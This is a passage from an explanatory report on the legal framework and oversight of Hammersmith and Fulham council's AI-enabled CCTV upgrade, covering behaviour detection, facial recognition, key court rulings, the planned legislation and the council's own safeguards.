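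The law requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place, so the council needs one for behaviour detection even if the software uses no biometric data. It must complete the assessment before using the software, and must consult the ICO if it cannot reduce a high risk. The council does not have to publish the result.

### What changed for automated decisions

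The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on decisions made by computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Previously, organisations could make such decisions only in a few situations. Since February 2026 they can generally do so if they tell the person, let them contest the decision, and provide a human to reconsider it. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use special category data, which includes health data and biometric data used for identification.

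An alert does not normally trigger these rules, because the operator decides what happens next. But the Act treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in making it. An operator who watches the clip and rejects most alerts clearly meets that test, but one who sends a patrol to every alert without looking may not. The same problem would arise if the council connected the software directly to fines. The evidence that staff ignore alerts or trust them too readily therefore has legal consequences, and the council's best proof of meaningful involvement would be a log of how often operators overrule the software.

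### Equality and the camera code

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires the council to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. The council must investigate and consider the software's likely effects on equality before deciding, but it can still go ahead if some of those effects are unequal. Officers listed equality risks for the cabinet, but most concerned facial recognition. If the council never asked how the behaviour detection software performs on disabled people, for example, it has a weak case that it met the duty for that part of the scheme.

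The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice comes from the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Under the code, every system should have a specific purpose and meet a pressing need, and its operators should be open about its use, review it regularly, and set clear rules about who can see the pictures. Councils must have regard to the code. Breaking it is not an offence and does not by itself make a council liable, but a court can take a breach into account.

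The code's requirement for a review matters most here. A purpose that justified a camera in 2015, when an operator looked at its pictures occasionally, does not automatically justify analysing every frame in 2026. The council could not meet this requirement with one general statement about crime for all 500 cameras.

### How South Wales Police lost

The main court case on this kind of technology was brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. He was present when South Wales Police used live facial recognition cameras to scan shoppers in the city in December 2017 and people near a protest in March 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found in his favour on three of five grounds.

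The judges accepted that facial recognition had some legal basis in data protection law, the camera code and the force's own policies. But together these left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The watchlist could include anyone "where intelligence is required", which could be almost anybody. The interference with Bridges's privacy therefore did not meet Article 8's requirement that it be "in accordance with the law".

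The court also found the force's data protection impact assessment inadequate. The force had assumed that the cameras did not breach Article 8, so the assessment did not deal properly with the risks that followed if they did.

The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, but the judges said this did not release the police from their own equality duty. They also said that having an officer check each match was not enough, because people make mistakes too.

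The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the use of facial recognition was disproportionate. They thought the effect on him was slight, and did not give it more weight because other people were also scanned. They did not ban facial recognition, and South Wales Police later resumed using it under new rules.

### How the Metropolitan Police won

Shaun Thompson, whom police stopped after a false match near London Bridge, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next major case. They argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use live facial recognition, and that this threatened free expression and peaceful protest.

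The force had written its policy with Bridges in mind. The policy defines who can go on a watchlist and restricts deployments to certain kinds of place, including hotspots identified from crime figures. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim and accepted that the policy limited officers' discretion enough to be lawful. The ruling does not bind the Court of Appeal, and the High Court did not decide whether the technology is a good idea or whether every operation under the policy is justified.

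So the two cases fit together. The same technology was unlawful under vague rules and lawful under more precise ones.

### How far the rulings apply to a council looking for behaviour

The points about equality and impact assessments apply almost unchanged here, because those duties bind councils as well as police forces. If Hammersmith and Fulham's supplier refuses to explain how it trained or tested its software, the council will have the same problem as South Wales Police, and pointing to the council's operators will not solve it.

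Behaviour detection has no watchlist, so the closest equivalent to asking who may be targeted is asking which behaviours the software may look for. A rule that it may alert operators to a person on the ground is fairly precise, but a rule that it may look for "suspicious behaviour" leaves the supplier and the control room to decide what that means, much as "where intelligence is required" left discretion to the police. The question of where the cameras may operate applies directly, and "500 existing cameras" gives no criterion for choosing locations.

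The council would have a decent reply, because the Court of Appeal said that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the rules must be. Software that raises an alert about a fight without identifying anyone is less intrusive than scanning every face, so a court might accept looser rules. It might even decide that the software barely interferes with privacy, if the council discards the analysis of everyone who triggers no alert.

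However, the police cases were about operations that lasted a few hours, with signs and officers present, and South Wales Police almost immediately deleted the face templates of people who did not match. The council's cameras run day and night, and some residents cannot get home without passing one. The slight effect on a man scanned twice is a poor guide to the effect on someone whom software assesses several times a day. This argument is much stronger if operators can go from an alert to a search for the person's face or clothes.

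The April judgment gives some support to the council's 20 live facial recognition cameras, provided they use a police watchlist and follow rules as detailed as the force's. It gives much less support to the council's own searches of recorded footage by face, for which no comparable policy is public. The judges were not asked to rule on behaviour detection, so the judgment does not amount to approval of it.

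### The law the government is planning

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with facial recognition or behaviour detection. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) describes police in England and Wales as having introduced facial recognition in a "legal vacuum", whereas the Scottish government intends to ensure it is lawful before police start using it. The government's own word, "patchwork", is more accurate than "vacuum", because there were existing rules, which South Wales Police broke.

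The Home Office consulted on a new framework for law enforcement from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Most of the consultation concerned identifying people. The *Equalities impact assessment* (2025) published with it gives examples such as finding wanted people and keeping those with football banning orders out of an area. The consultation also covered "inferential" technology, which would include aggression detection.

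The government replied to the consultation on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government intends to legislate for "law enforcement and other public bodies" and to create an independent oversight body that takes over and expands the work of existing ones. The phrase "other public bodies" goes beyond the consultation's title and may address the Local Government Association's warning against leaving councils out.

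It isn't clear how much of a council's work the new facial recognition rules would cover. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, said he was pleased that the framework would "extend across public services, not just law enforcement". EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes a narrower scope, covering law enforcement and "limited safeguarding uses" in England and Wales. Under that scope, the new law might cover a council's search for a missing child but not its use of cameras to look for fights, unless the law treated that as law enforcement.

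The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises one statutory code for the police and another for private companies, but does not mention one for councils. Several of its other promises would affect Hammersmith and Fulham if they applied to it:

- Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race would be compulsory for any technology used by law enforcement. No such results are public for behaviour detection software.
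- Police could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in the area. Fixed cameras that run all day might struggle with this, although in a busy shopping street it is a low bar.
- The new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The announcement reserves this for "extreme cases".

The first version of the new Act may not cover behaviour detection. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster said it was essential for Parliament to be able to add other technologies later, especially as video analytics would "radically evolve" what ordinary cameras can do. That suggests he does not expect the Act to cover everything at first. He also asked who would decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, what would go into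 the Act and what into a code, and whether the new body would have enough money. The first question matters most for aggression detection, because there is so little evidence that it works on streets.

The proposals are due to go into a Police Reform Bill, which the government had still not introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November 2026. Parliament would then have to pass it, and the Home Office would have to write the codes and set up the watchdog. Hammersmith and Fulham's upgrade is due to finish in 2027/28 and could be largely complete before any new rules take effect.

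### The council's own checks

Until then, much depends on the council's internal checks. The cabinet report called for impact assessments, and the council has described several other safeguards. There is little public evidence that anyone has applied them to the 500-camera upgrade.

| Check | What the council has said | Public evidence for the 500 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Required | None published, as far as is known |
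| Equality analysis | Required | Officers listed risks for the cabinet, mostly about facial recognition |
| AI risk assessment | Mandatory for every AI function | None published, as far as is known |
| Ethics Board review | Large AI projects reviewed before they start | No review reported |
| Scrutiny by councillors | Committees examine decisions for residents | Full council debate, but no known committee inquiry into behaviour detection |
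| Human review | An operator checks every facial recognition match | No figures, and no specific promise for behaviour alerts |

The council may have carried out the checks without publishing the documents. Councils often keep impact assessments internal, sometimes because they describe weak points in security. But without published documents, residents cannot tell whether the checks were done carefully or at all, although the council's motion promised "transparency" along with oversight.

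The Ethics Board is the newest safeguard. Altun calls its oversight "independent", but senior council officers run it. Its members have expertise in law, IT, data protection, public health, social care and human resources, a sensible mix for spotting problems. But they work for the council, which wants the software and earns money from its control room. A board like this can improve a project but is badly placed to stop one that the cabinet has already approved and announced. Adding a few residents and an outside specialist in computer vision would help, as would publishing the board's decisions.

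The same paper identifies the risk that AI features in off-the-shelf products can bypass internal oversight, which applies to the camera upgrade. The council addresses this risk by questioning suppliers and having a Contract Assurance Board examine purchases. Those checks happen at the time of purchase, but a camera's aggression detector can be switched on long afterwards. The AI risk assessment is supposed to cover all AI functions, new and existing, so it should catch this if staff treat every newly enabled function as a new case.

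Councillors have had some chances to ask questions. The community safety committee discussed the network in July 2024, when the plan did not include facial recognition. The committee next met after the cabinet vote on 18 November 2025. *Policy and Accountability Committees' Update Report* (Abbott, 2026) lists two items from that meeting: an update on policing and a briefing on services dealing with violence against women and girls. Three members later watched the police use live facial recognition at Westfield on 28 November. The visit was worthwhile, but it taught them about police vans and watchlists, not the software their own council was buying.

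Six days after that meeting, the Policy and Oversight Board received the paper that mentioned "behavioural analytics". Members were asked to note "substantial progress" in AI governance. A councillor could have asked what "behavioural analytics" meant, but the phrase was easy to miss.

The contract needed only an officer's decision, due in January 2026, and the outcome does not appear to be public. Procurement law normally requires competition for a contract of this size but allows direct awards in some circumstances, such as through a framework agreement whose suppliers have already competed. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's notice does not identify the grounds for a direct award.

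Human review has not been tested on the live cameras because they were not yet running when Liberty Investigates asked in August 2026. The closest thing to a commitment to human review of behaviour alerts is a general statement in Altun's paper that all the council's AI tools have human oversight.

### Who could investigate or challenge the scheme

The ICO has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, inspect a system, order an organisation to stop using data, and impose fines. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check when staff arrived at work. It can act on a complaint from a resident or on its own initiative, and the council would have to show it the impact assessment.

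The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner promotes the camera code and can advise or criticise councils, but cannot order them to do anything. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether a council has met the equality duty and can issue a compliance notice. It also intervened in the case against the Metropolitan Police and argued that the force's policy was unlawful. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can look into individual complaints after the council has had a chance to respond. Its recommendations are not binding, but councils usually accept them.

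A resident or campaign group could also ask the High Court for judicial review. They would normally have to file promptly, and no later than three months after the decision. For the cabinet's vote, that period ended in December 2025, four months before Big Brother Watch disclosed the documents. A later decision to switch on aggression detection could start a new period, but challengers would need to learn of it in time. People personally affected by the software might also sue under the Human Rights Act, usually within a year, or claim compensation for a breach of data protection law.

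All of these routes are easier with the council's documents. Anyone can make a freedom of information request for the data protection impact assessment, the Ethics Board's minutes and the list of functions switched on at each camera. The council normally has 20 working days to reply. It can withhold details that would help criminals or damage a supplier's commercial interests, if the public interest favours secrecy. The requester can then appeal to the ICO. If the council has no impact assessment for software already analysing the street, it would have to say so, which would mean admitting a breach of the law.
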